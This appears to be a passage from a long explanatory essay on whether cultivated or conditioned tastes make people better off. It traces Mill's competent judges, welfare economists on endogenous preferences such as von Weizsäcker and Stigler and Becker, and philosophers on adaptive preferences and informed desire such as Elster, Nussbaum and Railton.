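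This is a reasonable defence, but it also admits as judges many of the people Mill wanted to exclude. If Socrates can judge debauchery from samples and reports, the fool can judge philosophy in the same way, though perhaps not as well. Gibbs accepts something like this, and concludes that other people's judgements of value need not rest on the testimony of the most cultivated. His example of Marx is also an easy one, because the workers' misery was plain to see, whereas an outsider would find it much harder to tell whether a contented card-player is missing anything.

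### Training a taste and then consulting it

The most serious charge, for anyone who wants to credit cultivation, is that the judges got their preference from the training whose value is in question. Calling the preference evidence does not by itself answer the charge. A thermometer reading is evidence of the temperature because it would have been different if the temperature had been different. Suppose that nine in ten people who take poetry lessons would come to prefer poetry if it were the better pleasure, but only three in ten would if it were the worse one. One graduate's preference should then turn even odds that poetry is better into odds of three to one. But if nine in ten would come to prefer it in either case, the preference is no evidence that poetry is better, however many graduates share it.

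Mill had particular reason to worry about this, because he believed that praise and blame can attach pleasure to almost anything. Millgram uses the same psychology to construct a reply for him, starting with the miser, a favourite example of both Mills. A miser associates five dollars with everything it could buy, such as a cappuccino, a bubble tea or a used paperback. Some of the pleasure of each spreads to the money, until the money seems better than any of them and he can't bear to spend it. If each purchase would be worth 3, the money feels worth 9. He is mistaken, because he can buy only one of the three. Most people discover this by spending money, so misers are rare, and money does not pass Mill's test.

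Millgram argues that liberty and great books acquire their value in the same way but without the mistake, because people do not use them up. A reader who keeps finding new things in *Vanity Fair* has good reason to value the book more than any single reading of it. So a preference can come from training and still be sound, as long as its object keeps providing what the person has learned to expect from it. The woman who took the poetry lessons can check this by reading more poems, but after the conditioning she would have nothing new to find.

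Even so, Millgram thinks some circularity may remain. He imagines an environment in which people get electric shocks whenever they have justice or liberty, and so never come to value either. Mill would have to disregard these people's verdict, but it is not clear how he could do so without assuming that their society is bad, and the test was supposed to help decide what sort of society to build. Millgram also notes that Mill's theory of association is defunct as psychology.

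Clark treats training as learning to perceive. An oil painter can see the difference between zinc white and flake white, which a layperson can't. A practised listener hears the structure of Miles Davis's "Flamenco Sketches" where a beginner hears a pleasant noise. Clark reads Mill as holding that the good life consists in developing and using such capacities, and he defines pleasure as "the engagement of skilled passion with the world". On this view, pleasure is a sign that a capacity is in use, and training is no more reason to distrust the judges' preferences than to distrust the painter's eye.

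The comparison explains how people come to notice more, but it does less to show that what they notice is worth more. Anyone can test the painter with unlabelled samples of the two whites, but there is no similar test of whether jazz is worth the trouble of learning to hear. Gibbs points out that pushpin takes wit and skill, and that gloating over other people's misfortunes also requires faculties that no pig has. Clark thinks poetry differs from pushpin because it keeps opening up new pleasures, which is close to Millgram's point about *Vanity Fair*. Clark admits that he has not exactly argued that love and poetry belong to the best life. He asks his readers whether they would be satisfied if their children never made deep friendships.

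Anderson (1991), in *John Stuart Mill and Experiments in Living*, replies more directly that people can test an idea of the good life by living according to it. Her main example is Mill's own life, as Schliesser (2024) explains in *On Robert Owen and the History of Experiments in Living*. James Mill brought his son up on Bentham's theory, so if the theory was right, working for reform should have made the son happy. That would have given the theory some support. Instead he had his crisis, which Anderson argues Bentham's theory could not explain because it had no place for goods such as beauty and dignity.

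This replies directly to the charge about training, because Mill's verdict went against his own training. He found that he could not live by his education, though his father had spent years making sure that he would, so he had probably learned something his father did not teach him. If Mill had stayed cheerful, he might only have been repeating what he was taught, and his approval would have proved little, like that of the woman with ten years of leisure. Schliesser also remarks on how personal this kind of experiment is.

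### Training judges at will

Suppose that 100 people are competent to judge between poetry and pushpin, and that they prefer poetry by 60 to 40. A pushpin club then trains 30 more people, who can all enjoy a poem but prefer pushpin, so pushpin now wins by 70 to 60. The club has made pushpin better than poetry if the judges' verdict is what makes a pleasure better, but if the verdict is only evidence, the club has skewed that evidence without changing how good poetry is.

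Preferences that a trainer would have found hard to produce would still be informative. Examples are a taste for something the person's teachers despised, such as Mill's taste for Wordsworth, and a taste that survives when the person learns how she acquired it. Mill had found that analysis dissolves pleasures that rest on praise alone. Millgram expects the higher pleasures to withstand analysis because they involve no mistake for it to expose, but he admits that Mill's psychology does not fully explain why they would. A sufficiently thorough trainer might also be able to make a taste resistant to analysis.

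Judges fully trained in both pleasures would seem to give neither side an advantage, and for some pairs of pleasures they are easy to find. Gibbs describes a keen theatregoer and athlete who may be unable to choose between an excellent play and a fine afternoon of sport. Another character has two sets of friends, one with brilliant conversation and mediocre food, the other with superb food and dull conversation. He prefers the conversation, but would not give up the dinners even if he could visit his clever friends as often as he liked. These people are as close to Mill's ideal judge as anyone could be, and they want some of each pleasure.

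Such a judge may be impossible to find for whole ways of life. Nobody can spend the same forty years as a monk and as a libertine, and whichever life came first would change what the second was like. Mill thought that many people had "broken down in an ineffectual attempt to combine both" kinds of pleasure. Equal hours of training would not guarantee equal capacities either. To check this, someone would have to compare how much the judge could enjoy each life, which is very close to the question the judge is supposed to answer.

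Even a perfect judge could only tell the woman with ten years of leisure that poetry is the better pleasure for people who can enjoy both. She cannot yet enjoy both, and she wants to know whether learning to do so is worth a dull year and the loss of some of her pleasure in light entertainment. Gibbs thinks Mill could accept that the life that is best in itself would not suit everyone, since *On Liberty* defends at length letting different people live differently. Somebody advising her would have to estimate how much she in particular stands to gain. Mill's judges can say which of two pleasures they prefer, but their preference does not show how much better that pleasure is, and they can speak only for people who already have the taste.

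## Economists on welfare when tastes change, from 1953

Mill needed judges to rank pleasures, but economists have mostly tried to do without them by letting each person judge her own case. In standard welfare economics, which compares policies by their effects on people's welfare, a change benefits someone if she prefers what she gets to what she had. An economist can therefore assess a change by observing what people choose, or finding out how much they would pay, without having an opinion about the value of poetry.

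Economists' test of comparing what people would pay for a policy with what it costs works as long as the policy doesn't change their preferences. Suppose a town is considering a concert hall that would cost £4 million a year. Few of the residents have ever heard an orchestra, and together they would pay only £2 million a year, so the town decides against it. A similar town nearby built a hall twenty years ago, and its residents, who have got used to going, would pay £6 million a year to keep it. Both decisions pass the test, so neither town has a reason under the test to copy the other.

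Economists call preferences endogenous when the policy, institution or system under assessment partly produces them. The German economist Carl Christian von Weizsäcker (2013), in *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences*, compares them to a measuring rod whose length depends on the table it is measuring. He thinks economists assumed fixed tastes for so long because they saw no other way to rely on people's own preferences. Economists could also justify the assumption by leaving the formation of wants to psychologists, as Milton Friedman did. Friedman, whom Albert and Hahnel quote in *A Quiet Revolution in Welfare Economics*, thought this simplification legitimate if it helped economists to explain and predict. Albert and Hahnel reply that comparing the welfare people get from different economic systems depends largely on knowing how preferences form. Prediction is also a poor test for this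 purpose, because an economist could predict ticket sales in both towns perfectly and still not know which town had chosen better.

### Comparing satisfaction before and after

*Welfare economics of variable tastes* (Harsanyi, 1953) is an early treatment of the problem. Some comparisons hold through a change of taste without any special assumption. If a person would choose one thing over another with both her old and her new tastes, it is better for her whichever tastes the economist uses. In the example of the ten years' leisure, both her old and new selves would rather spend a year reading poetry than a year taking lessons. Both would therefore approve of a better teacher who could teach the same material in six months and leave the other six for reading.

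That helps in choosing a teacher, but not in deciding whether to have lessons, because the two selves disagree about poetry and entertainment. To decide that, the economist has to assume, as the yearly sum does, that both selves mark on the same scale. By the 1950s many economists were unwilling to assume this, because choices show how a person ranks things but not how much she gets from each. If the later self chooses a poem over a comedy, we learn that she now gets more from the poem, but not whether she gets more from it than she used to get from comedies.

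The difficulty is much the same as in comparing two people, which Harsanyi was more willing to do than most of his colleagues. Comparing a woman with her later self seems easier, because she can remember both periods. But she no longer likes the comedies, so her memory is not independent evidence of how much she enjoyed them. If the assumption holds, the yearly sum is legitimate and the lessons count as a gain, but so does the conditioning.

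### Small steps that she approves

In 1971 von Weizsäcker proposed a way of comparing lives without putting different tastes on one scale, and worked it out for two goods. He recalls in *The Welfare Economics of Adaptive Preferences* (2005) that nobody followed it up, because many theorists believed it would not extend to more than two.

He starts from two ways of living, where people prefer whichever one they are used to. The woman with ten years of leisure is an example, since she prefers entertainment at first and poetry later. Jumping from either life to the other looks like a loss to someone used to the first. But she might be able to move from entertainment to poetry in small steps, welcoming each one when she takes it and letting her tastes adjust before the next. If no such series of steps leads back, poetry is in one sense the better life.

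A simplified version of von Weizsäcker's own example shows how this can happen. A woman spends *p* hours a week on poetry and *e* hours on entertainment, and has done so long enough for her tastes to settle. Someone offers her *p*′ and *e*′ hours instead. Her tastes give each activity a weight equal to the hours she is used to, so she values the new week at −(*p*/*p*′ + *e*/*e*′). By the same formula, her present week is worth −2, so she accepts the offer if *p*/*p*′ + *e*/*e*′ is less than 2.

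| Hours of poetry and entertainment now | Hours offered | *p*/*p*′ + *e*/*e*′ | Her answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 9 | 4 and 5 | 1/4 + 9/5 = 2.05 | No |
| 1 and 9 | 2 and 7 | 1/2 + 9/7 = 1.79 | Yes |
| 2 and 7 | 4 and 5 | 2/4 + 7/5 = 1.90 | Yes |

She refuses to go straight to four hours of poetry, but she gets there willingly in two steps, and no series of steps she would accept leads back. The average of two positive numbers is never less than the square root of their product, so if *p*/*p*′ + *e*/*e*′ is less than 2, then *p*′ × *e*′ must be greater than *p* × *e*. Every step she accepts therefore raises the product of the two numbers of hours, from 9 to 14 to 20, and returning to one and nine would lower it. Von Weizsäcker calls such a quantity a "quasi-utility function". It gives a fixed ranking of all the possible weeks, although her tastes keep changing and she doesn't use it to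 choose. One week ranks above another exactly when a series of steps she would accept leads from the second to the first.

To support this ranking, von Weizsäcker assumes that people who could either stay as they are or go through a series of improvements would choose the improvements, even knowing that their tastes would change along the way. He calls this the Improvement Axiom and considers it a weak assumption. It is the only place where he compares one set of tastes with another.

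### Chains that go round in a circle

The ranking would be useless if a chain of improvements could end where it began. Von Weizsäcker imagines a man who sells his piano for €500, misses it, and buys a similar one for €700. Then somebody gives him €200. He has welcomed every transaction but is back where he started. This can happen to people whose tastes turn against whatever they have. Von Weizsäcker expects such people to be rare, because others would make a living out of exploiting them.

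He thinks most people lean the other way. If they prefer a new thing while they are still used to the old one, they will also prefer it once they are used to it. He mentions the Prussian kings, who had great trouble getting their subjects to eat potatoes, although the subjects came to prefer them once they ate them. He calls such preferences adaptive. Philosophers usually use the word more narrowly, for people who stop wanting what they cannot have.

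Leaning towards what one has is not quite enough to prevent circles. Suppose a man ranks three hobbies according to the one he practises now:

- As a chess player, he puts gardening first, then chess, then fishing.
- As a gardener, he puts fishing first, then gardening, then chess.
- As an angler, he puts chess first, then fishing, then gardening.

A man moves from chess to gardening, then to fishing, then back to chess. He welcomes each move, and afterwards he still prefers the new hobby to the one he has just given up. Von Weizsäcker (2014), in *Adaptive Preferences and Institutional Stability*, claims that chains of welcomed moves never return to their starting point if and only if preferences are adaptive. But the hobbies follow the pattern of a counterexample in von Weizsäcker's 2013 draft, and he accepts that the result needs further assumptions. Preferences must vary smoothly with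 the quantities, more of everything must be better, and the preferences that go with different habits can cross only in restricted ways. In his 2005 paper, he had assumed that chains do not circle.

### Whether she would take the first step

On this account, the lessons count as a gain if a chain of welcome steps leads from entertainment to poetry. The lessons in the opening example do not form such a chain, because the woman's first step is a year she rates at −2 when she could have a year at 5. A gentler course might form one, perhaps by starting with the lyrics of songs she already likes. The account does better than the yearly ratings in one respect, which is that it does not count conditioning as a gain. The conditioned woman watches the same programmes as before, and the long-run ranking compares what people do, not how pleased they are with it.

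Von Weizsäcker is less strict in his own examples. He points out that parents who make a child practise the piano expect the child to enjoy playing as an adult, which makes sense only if tastes lean towards what people are used to. He is right, but a child who hates practising has not approved the first step. He also praises "preference entrepreneurs", who introduce things that most people would have rejected beforehand but later regard as improvements. People approve of these changes only afterwards, and the woman with ten years of leisure would approve of either course afterwards.

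Von Weizsäcker's theorem also assumes that people with the same budget end up making the same choices whatever tastes they start with. The woman seems not to fit this assumption, since she will stay with entertainment if she never has the lessons and with poetry if she does. The theorem therefore does not guarantee a complete ranking for her. Von Weizsäcker discusses such cases briefly and thinks people in them will probably settle on something better than any similar option but not the best they could reach, which fits someone who has never learned to read a poem.

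### Whether settled habits have authority

Pollak (1976), the first critic of the long-run ranking, was mainly concerned with whether it exists. His paper *Habit formation and long-run utility functions* gave a counterexample to the 1971 paper's conjecture. He studied a large family of cases in which habits build up in proportion to past consumption and spending on each good rises in a straight line with income. In these cases, a long-run utility function exists only if the short-run one is additive, meaning it is a sum of separate parts, one for each good.

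Cultivation is unlikely to fit this condition. Someone who knows some Greek history will get more out of a poem about Troy, so the poem's value to them depends on what they know. Von Weizsäcker's later theorem covers any number of goods, but it does not refute the counterexample. It applies only where chains do not circle and settled habits do not depend on the starting point. At least one of the theorem's assumptions must fail in the cases where Pollak found no long-run function.

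Pollak's other objection applies even where a long-run function exists. The function describes where people's choices settle once their habits have caught up, and that does not make it a measure of welfare. The two-good example supports his objection. With ten hours a week to divide as she likes, the woman will eventually settle at five hours of each activity, which is also where the product of the hours is largest. If a television company quadrupled the weight that her tastes give to entertainment, whatever her habits, she would settle at two hours of poetry and eight of entertainment, and the new long-run function would rank that division highest. An official who used the function to measure her welfare would have to conclude that the company had changed what was good for her.

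Von Weizsäcker could reply that he claimed only that she had approved each step, not that she was happier at the end. The dispute is then about how much a series of approvals is worth. In the table, she refuses to go straight to four hours of poetry but accepts them in two steps. A man who bets a little more each month might also end up somewhere he would have refused to go at the start. Perhaps the woman refused because she could not yet see the point of poetry, while the man would have refused because he could see clearly where he was heading, but the ranking does not distinguish the two cases.

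### One taste and a growing stock of skill

George Stigler and Gary Becker, two economists at the University of Chicago, denied that the tastes by which people judge their welfare change at all. Stigler and Becker (1977) took their Latin title, *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* ("there is no disputing about tastes"), to mean that tastes are like the Rocky Mountains, which are the same for everyone and will still be there next year. People usually take the phrase as advice to stop arguing. They thought economists should look for a change in prices or incomes when behaviour changes.

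Music is their first example. The Victorian economist Alfred Marshall had remarked that the more good music a man hears, the stronger his taste for it is likely to become. He treated this as a change in the man. Stigler and Becker answered that the man has the same taste as before and has become better at listening. In their theory, people do not get satisfaction directly from concert tickets. They use goods, time and skill to produce the things they really want, and one of these is music appreciation. A listener's satisfaction depends on two products:

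*U* = *U*(*M*, *Z*)

Here *M* is the amount of music appreciation and *Z* is everything else. The function *U* never changes. She produces appreciation from the time she spends on music, *t*, and her "consumption capital", *S*, which is her stock of training and experience:

*M* = *M*(*t*, *S*)

More time produces more appreciation, and so does more capital. Capital also makes each hour more productive. The stock at time *j* depends on how much appreciation she has produced in the past and on her education, *E*:

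*S*ⱼ = *h*(*M*ⱼ₋₁, *M*ⱼ₋₂, …, *E*ⱼ)

In a simple case, appreciation equals hours of listening multiplied by capital, and the listener values an hour of her time at £12. As a beginner with a capital of 1, she gets one unit of appreciation from an hour, so the unit costs her £12. When her capital has grown to 4, an hour produces four units at £3 each. She consumes more music because it has become cheaper for her, just as she might eat more strawberries in June, when they are cheaper. Listening early on is also an investment. If the beginner's first unit will save her £5 worth of time in later years, its true cost is only £7. This could explain why people put up with dull practice, and why they are less inclined to start at eighty, when they have fewer years left to benefit.

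Stigler and Becker call addiction to music beneficial and addiction to heroin harmful. By "harmful" they mean only that past use makes later enjoyment harder to produce. Each dose of heroin reduces the user's capital for producing euphoria, so he needs more heroin for the same euphoria, and he may use more while getting less out of it. They add that a user who correctly foresaw the consequences would be worse off if somebody stopped him from using the drug. The distinction is still useful, because a provider who leaves people needing more and more for the same enjoyment has not cultivated them.

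### What the single taste leaves out

On this theory, it is easy to count the lessons as a benefit. The woman has always wanted what poetry gives, and her ratings of 1 and 8 measure how much of it she gets from a year's reading before and after training. The sum that used her earlier ratings throughout was then simply a mistake, because it valued nine years of reading as if she had learned nothing. The lessons are an investment in which she gives up 7 points in the first year and gains points in the other nine. Her falling interest in entertainment needs a separate explanation, but the theory allows for one, such as a loss of skill at being amused.

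The theory can fit almost anything, because nobody can observe appreciation or the stock of capital directly. If the woman buys more poetry books, an economist can say that her taste for poetry has grown, or that her taste for appreciation is constant and she now produces it more efficiently. Both descriptions can fit the same purchases. Stigler and Becker admit that their thesis has no direct proof, and recommend it because it gives more useful predictions. That may be a good reason to describe her as one judge when predicting what she will buy, but it does not show that the 1 and the 8 are on the same scale. Harsanyi had to assume a common scale for two sets of tastes, and Stigler and Becker get one only by assuming that there is a single set.

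Some of the predictions seem right. More education should make listening more productive, which would explain why educated people consume more good music, or, as Stigler and Becker put it, "music that educated people like". *Demand*, a survey of research on the demand for the arts, mentions an Italian study by Favaro and Frateschi, who found that people who take part in musical activities listen to all kinds of music, while others listen selectively to popular music. This looks like cultivation in Mill's sense, since the musicians are interested in more things. But people who already like many kinds of music may be more likely to take up an instrument, and a theory of changing tastes would also predict this pattern.

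Stigler and Becker also apply the theory to advertising, which they say increases sales by making people believe, "correctly or incorrectly", that they get more from the product. Whether the belief is true makes no difference to predicting sales, but it surely matters for judging welfare, since otherwise a false belief about a brand of jewellery would count in the same way as an ear for music. Conditioning the woman to enjoy light entertainment would likewise count as building up her capital for watching television. Near the end, Stigler and Becker say that they would welcome an explanation of why some people become addicted to alcohol and others to Mozart, which a parent would want to know before deciding what to teach a child.

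### Culture as a skill of consumption

In *The Joyless Economy* (1976), Tibor Scitovsky argued that people were buying the wrong things. He distinguished comfort, which relieves pain and bother, from stimulation, which people enjoy for its own sake. The two are close to Mill's tranquillity and excitement. Mill considered those natural allies, but Scitovsky thought that comfort and pleasure often conflict, and that Americans had chosen too much comfort.

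Scitovsky's explanation was that stimulation takes skill. Reason's review *The Joyless Economy* (1977) summarizes the argument. People enjoy novelty most when it is mixed with something familiar, and they can find something familiar in a new work only if they have already learned something related to it. A listener who knows how a fugue usually goes will notice when the composer does something odd, but a beginner may hear only a lot of notes. This is why Scitovsky said that "the consumption of novelty is skilled consumption". In *Our Disdain for Culture*, a chapter of his book *The Joyless Economy*, Scitovsky (1992) defined culture as knowledge and blamed a bias in American education for turning people towards comfort.

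Comfort also has the advantage that people can enjoy it right away. The University of Cassino's *Extra-economic motivations*, which describes research based on his ideas, explains that stimulation has deeper effects, which build up as one activity leads to another, but takes more effort at the start because people need training to appreciate it. Suppose an evening of television is always worth 3, while a first concert is worth 1 and each later concert is worth 1 more than the last, up to a maximum of 8. Someone who always picks what she will enjoy most that evening will never go to a concert. Over ten evenings, she will get 30 from television instead of the 52 she could have had from concerts.

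Sellers have only a weak incentive to help beginners learn to enjoy what they sell. A concert hall could offer beginners cheap seats and talks before the performance, but once they have learned to listen, they can go to any other hall, so its rivals share the benefit. This is a reason to expect a shortage of cultivation even among people who would like some. Mill gave another reason, which was that those who need cultivation most seldom ask for it.

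On Scitovsky's account, the woman gains from her lessons but not from her conditioning, because only the lessons give her a skill and a supply of new things to use it on. Learning to play cards well would count as a gain for the same reason, so the account does not favour poetry in particular. It depends on the psychological claim that skilled stimulation satisfies people more than comfort does, whichever they choose. The main attraction of this standard is that it belongs to neither of the woman's two selves, so it needs another source. Di Giovinazzo, in *Cultural and Aesthetic Roots of the Joyless Economy*, traces it partly to the psychology of the 1960s and partly to Scitovsky's own life, including his early years in Budapest and his move to the consumer society of postwar America. A European who missed the culture he grew up with would be inclined to find Americans joyless, so the case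 for the standard depends heavily on the psychology.

The Wilson Quarterly's *What Do Consumers Really Want?* reports two responses to the book. Juliet Schor, an economist who studies leisure, agreed there was a gap between consumption and satisfaction but doubted that better-educated consumers were the solution. Amartya Sen defended Scitovsky against the charge of overriding people's choices. He argued that people who neglect stimulation have not chosen comfort after examining the alternatives. If they had, it would have been harder to press stimulation on them for their own good. His description may fit many people who watch television every night out of habit. But the woman with ten years of leisure could examine her alternatives carefully and still choose entertainment.

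## Telling cultivation from conditioning, from 1979

A woman who grew up in a village where only boys went to school has never read a page and says she has no wish to. Another woman took poetry lessons and now reads poems most evenings. A man injects heroin every morning and is content to continue. All three approve of their tastes, and any of them might still approve after thinking carefully about the alternatives. Yet most people would take only the poetry reader's approval as a sign that things had gone well for her. From 1979 onwards, philosophers proposed several criteria that might justify this distinction: how a taste arose, whether it would fade in other circumstances, what the person is able to do, and what they would want if they knew more.

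### Wants that shrink to fit

In the fable, a fox who cannot reach some grapes decides that they are sour. If welfare is the satisfaction of preferences, he loses nothing when somebody keeps the grapes from him. The Norwegian philosopher Jon Elster objected that the fox stopped wanting the grapes only because he could not have them, so his lack of interest is a poor reason for keeping them from him. *Sour grapes – utilitarianism and the genesis of wants* (Elster, 1982) calls a preference adaptive if what is available has shaped it in this way. The village woman has an adaptive preference if she lost interest in reading because no school would take her. If people's wants always shrank to fit their circumstances, every policy would satisfy them, so their preferences would give a government no guidance.

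Elster thought that adaptation happens without a person's awareness. Wanting many impossible things is a strain, and some drive relieves it by removing the wants. But a person can also notice that she is frustrated and set out to want different things, as the Stoics and Buddhists recommended. Elster called this character planning and thought it compatible with autonomy, by which he meant roughly that a person's wants are her own. The two processes often have different results. In a less than perfect marriage, adaptation typically leads a man to dwell on the faults of the women who rejected him, while planning typically leads him to cultivate the good points of the one who accepted him. Adaptation also tends to overshoot, so that people want even less than they could get.

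If the woman with ten years of leisure enrolled in the lessons because she wanted to become someone who enjoys poetry, she would be planning her character. Her wish would be a meta-preference, a preference about which preferences to have, and the lessons would fulfill it. But if she had wished to enjoy television more and signed up for the year of conditioning, her history would be just as good.

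It is also hard to say what makes planning better than adaptation. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, finds three answers in Elster's book *Sour Grapes* (1983) and rejects them all. Elster called adaptation "purely causal", but planning works through causes too. He also called adaptation unconscious, but people form most of their preferences unconsciously, including the desire to eat or sleep, and nobody thinks worse of them for that. Finally, he said that drives produce adaptive preferences and meta-preferences produce planned ones. Colburn responds with a case from the philosopher Marilyn Friedman. A wife brought up to obey her husband does not want to wash the dishes, and wishes she did not have such disobedient desires. Her meta-preference comes from her upbringing, while her reluctance to wash the dishes seems more truly her own.

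Colburn instead asks whether an influence is covert, meaning that it can explain a preference only while the person is unaware of it. The fox cannot think "I find the grapes sour because I can't reach them" and go on finding them sour. But a poetry teacher can tell his pupils exactly what he is doing and why, and they will hear the metre just as clearly. This gives a principled reason to exempt teachers, who also shape wants on purpose, from Elster's blanket condemnation of people who deliberately manipulate others' wants. The test also fits Mill's experience of losing his zeal for reform once he had traced it to his father's praise.

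The test is less useful for the heroin user, who may fully understand how the drug produces his craving and still crave it. Conditioning done openly would also pass the test if the woman could read a full account of the procedure and still enjoy her programmes. Covert influence may be a good reason to distrust a preference, but its absence does not show that the person has learned anything.

### Putting the person back

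Elster also distinguished adaptation from learning by whether the change is reversible: adaptation is, and learning usually is not. He drew this test from a remark by Amartya Sen about farm labourers. A labourer may turn down a better-paid factory job because he prefers the countryside, but Sen pointed out that this reluctance does not mean he will always dislike the city. Elster asked why he would change his mind. If he learned what city life was like, returning to the farm would not by itself undo the change. If he merely got used to the city, he would get used to the farm again. Each place would then produce a preference for itself, so his preferences would give no reason to choose either.

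Applying this test to the poetry reader would mean taking away her books for five years and seeing whether she still wanted them. If she did, her taste would count as learned. But a taste like hers can die of neglect, as Mill warned. If she lost interest, her love of poetry would be classed with the labourer's habits, even though what she had heard in the poems was really there. Any taste that depends on a skill that needs practice is likely to fail the test for the same reason.

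The heroin user is likely to pass the test. After five years in prison without the drug he may want it as much as ever, and by that measure his craving would count as something he had learned about heroin. Elster acknowledged that addiction is sometimes irreversible and that people can lose what they have learned. He claimed only that reversibility was the most useful sign in cases like the labourer's.

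The test for the village woman is to open a school. If she then starts wanting to read, her earlier indifference was adaptive. Elster expected people with adaptive preferences to respond to new options by adapting to them or by ceasing to adapt at all. But a woman of sixty may see the class and still not want to join, because her preferences were fixed long ago. Elster also suggested that if people are free to do a thing and free not to do it, necessity cannot have shaped their wish to do it. That seems wrong in her case, since she is free to choose once the school is open, but necessity shaped her wants in childhood. His conclusion at the end of the article, that "ethics needs history", is closer to the truth.

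Reversibility would also be a bad target for a provider, because conditioning would pass the test if it were thorough enough to last. A provider who wanted credit would therefore have a reason to condition people more thoroughly.

Elster also tentatively offered a more formal condition. When a person's options change, she may become indifferent between two things she used to rank, or start to rank two things she used to consider equal, but she should not reverse a ranking. If *P*₁ is strict preference with the first set of options and *P*₂ with the second, there should be no *x* and *y* such that *x* *P*₁ *y* and *y* *P*₂ *x*. The fox may give up on grapes, but he should not also switch from preferring raspberries to preferring strawberries. In another of Elster's examples, a free man would rather be a prisoner in a concentration camp than a guard, but once inside, he might come to prefer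 being a guard even to being free. A Stoic could become indifferent between freedom and prison and still refuse to be a guard.

The poetry lessons reverse a ranking, because the woman with ten years of leisure preferred entertainment to poetry before them and poetry to entertainment afterwards. Whether this breaks Elster's condition depends on whether the lessons changed her options. The library held the same poems all along, but she could not enjoy them before the lessons, so either answer is reasonable. Elster would have exempted her, because he thought that ethics requires people to learn by trying things and that the resulting preferences should count. But then someone has to decide whether the change was learning before applying the condition, and the condition cannot help with that decision.

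### Contentment and what people can do

Elster used the Industrial Revolution to argue that releasing people from adaptive preferences can be good even when it makes them less satisfied. He gave no figures, but an invented example illustrates the point. Villagers rate village life at 6 and think they would rate factory life at 5. After industry raises their standards, they rate village life at 2, their present life at 4, and a richer industrial life at 8. Adding up the ratings people give at the time shows a fall from 6 to 4, although nobody wants to go back. Elster did not believe that the smallest loss of welfare must always outweigh "the largest increase in autonomy", and he added that nobody wants to solve social problems with large doses of tranquillizers.

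This is a useful corrective to the yearly sum, but it could also be used to excuse almost any provider whose pupils become unhappy. Elster accepted that at some point the pursuit of more goods becomes an addiction. He also admitted that his argument had a gap, because frustration may come from unrealistic hopes instead of higher standards. He discussed a finding from *The American Soldier*, a study of the US Army published in 1949, that soldiers in branches with better chances of promotion were more frustrated about promotion. The frequent promotions may have inflated their hopes, or these soldiers may have allowed themselves to want something that soldiers elsewhere had given up on, and the level of frustration is the same on either explanation.

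Sen and the American philosopher Martha Nussbaum avoid this difficulty by looking at people's capabilities, which are the things they are able to do and be. Crocker's *Critique of Alternatives* (2008) analyses their criticisms of theories that assess development by commodities, utility or basic needs. A book is of no use to someone who cannot read it, so commodities are a poor guide, and so is satisfaction, because people who have never had much may be content with little. Breakey's *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight* treats Sen and Nussbaum's objection to adaptive preferences as separate from Elster's charge that such preferences are not autonomous. On the capability approach, nobody needs to find out how the village woman came to be indifferent to reading, because being unable to read a contract or a medicine label is a loss to her whether she minds or not.

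Capabilities also distinguish the lessons from the conditioning more clearly than a person's history does. The lessons leave the woman able to follow a poem, which she could not do before, while the conditioning gives her no new ability. For the heroin user, the relevant capabilities are holding a job, looking after his children and going a day without the drug. Capabilities are less informative about taste. A pupil who learned to read poems well but loathed every one would have gained the same capability, so a high score would not show that the lessons had given her any lasting interest.

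The standard objection is that somebody has to choose which capabilities matter, and a philosopher who loves books will probably favor her own tastes by including literacy. Nussbaum's list in *Women and Human Development* (2000) includes the use of the senses, imagination and thought, with an adequate education to develop them. Against the charge of paternalism, she argued that a government should give adults the capability and let them decide whether to use it, since a person with enough food can still choose to fast but a starving person cannot. She offered the list for people of different religions and outlooks to agree on and revise, and expected each country to fill in the details. She also argued that leaving customs alone is not neutral, because customs may prevent some people from choosing.

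The distinction between having a capability and using it largely answers the objection, though it works better for food than for poetry. An adult who is fasting can eat whenever she likes, but a woman who skipped every poetry lesson has only the opportunity to acquire the capability. Nussbaum allowed governments to require more of children than of adults, much as Mill wanted compulsory elementary education. The theorist's values still have some influence, since someone must decide what children will learn, and agreement is a weaker safeguard if the people agreeing all went to similar schools.

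A different worry is that suspicion of adaptive preferences leads people to condemn too many good lives. A runner whose knees give out may take up swimming and come to love it. Her options have shaped her preference, but it would be foolish to tell her that she really wants to run. Bruckner argues in *In defense of adaptive preferences* that many preferences other philosophers dismiss as sour grapes are fully rational and worth pursuing. He judges them by whether the person endorses them on reflection. The village woman might know hundreds of songs by heart and prefer singing them to learning the alphabet, and nobody should discount her love of singing merely because the school was closed to her.

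Bruckner's proposal relies heavily on reflection. The wife in Friedman's example might reflect for a long time and still endorse her obedience, because her upbringing also taught her what to look for when she reflects. Bruckner grants that some reflection is inadequate, and that requiring full information about every alternative would be too demanding. Other philosophers had tried to develop a workable version of the stronger requirement.

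### What she would want if she knew more

Many philosophers identify a person's good with what she would want if she were well informed. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, explains why with two examples. A woman may desperately want to marry her high-school sweetheart without knowing that they are incompatible, and someone else has no desire for pineapple because he has never tasted it. Sobel traces the idea to Mill's competent judges. The main change is that the judge is now an improved version of the person herself, so there is no need to choose a jury.

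In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), the American philosopher Richard Brandt called a desire rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which a person repeatedly brings the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible and at the right moments, and reasons about them without mistakes. Nobody praises or scolds her, so any change comes from facts and logic alone. A man who has hated the sea since a childhood fright might lose his aversion by repeatedly picturing calm days on the beach.

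Mill's crisis looks rather like an accidental course of this therapy. His pleasure in the public good disappeared when he thought about where it came from, while his love of mountains survived. If the therapy tests which desires are worth having, he should have concluded that caring about mankind was the irrational one, which is an awkward result. The heroin user presents the opposite problem. His craving does not rest on any belief about heroin, so he can contemplate the facts every day and still crave it, and the desire would then be rational by Brandt's test.

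Peter Railton, another American philosopher, argued in *Facts and Values* (1986) that an informed person's own desires may have little to do with the uninformed person's good. If the woman with ten years of leisure knew everything about poetry, she might long to read difficult poems that would bore her as she is. Railton therefore identified her good instead with what a fully and vividly informed version of herself would want her actual self to want. This improves the answer for the heroin user, whose informed self might share the craving and still want him to be free of it. The village woman's informed self could consider her age and circumstances before recommending that she learn to read.

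The philosopher David Enoch doubted that anyone who bases welfare on desires has a reason to improve those desires first. People clean a watch so that it shows the right time, which does not depend on the watch. If the watch made it five o'clock by pointing to five, there would be nothing to correct. Enoch suspected that philosophers imagine better-informed desires because they already have some idea of the right answer. Sobel replied that the information is meant to let a person respond to the option as it really is. A taster comparing ice cream flavours can cleanse her palate between samples, and change their order in case lingering toothpaste affected the first one, without anyone knowing in advance which flavour she ought to like.

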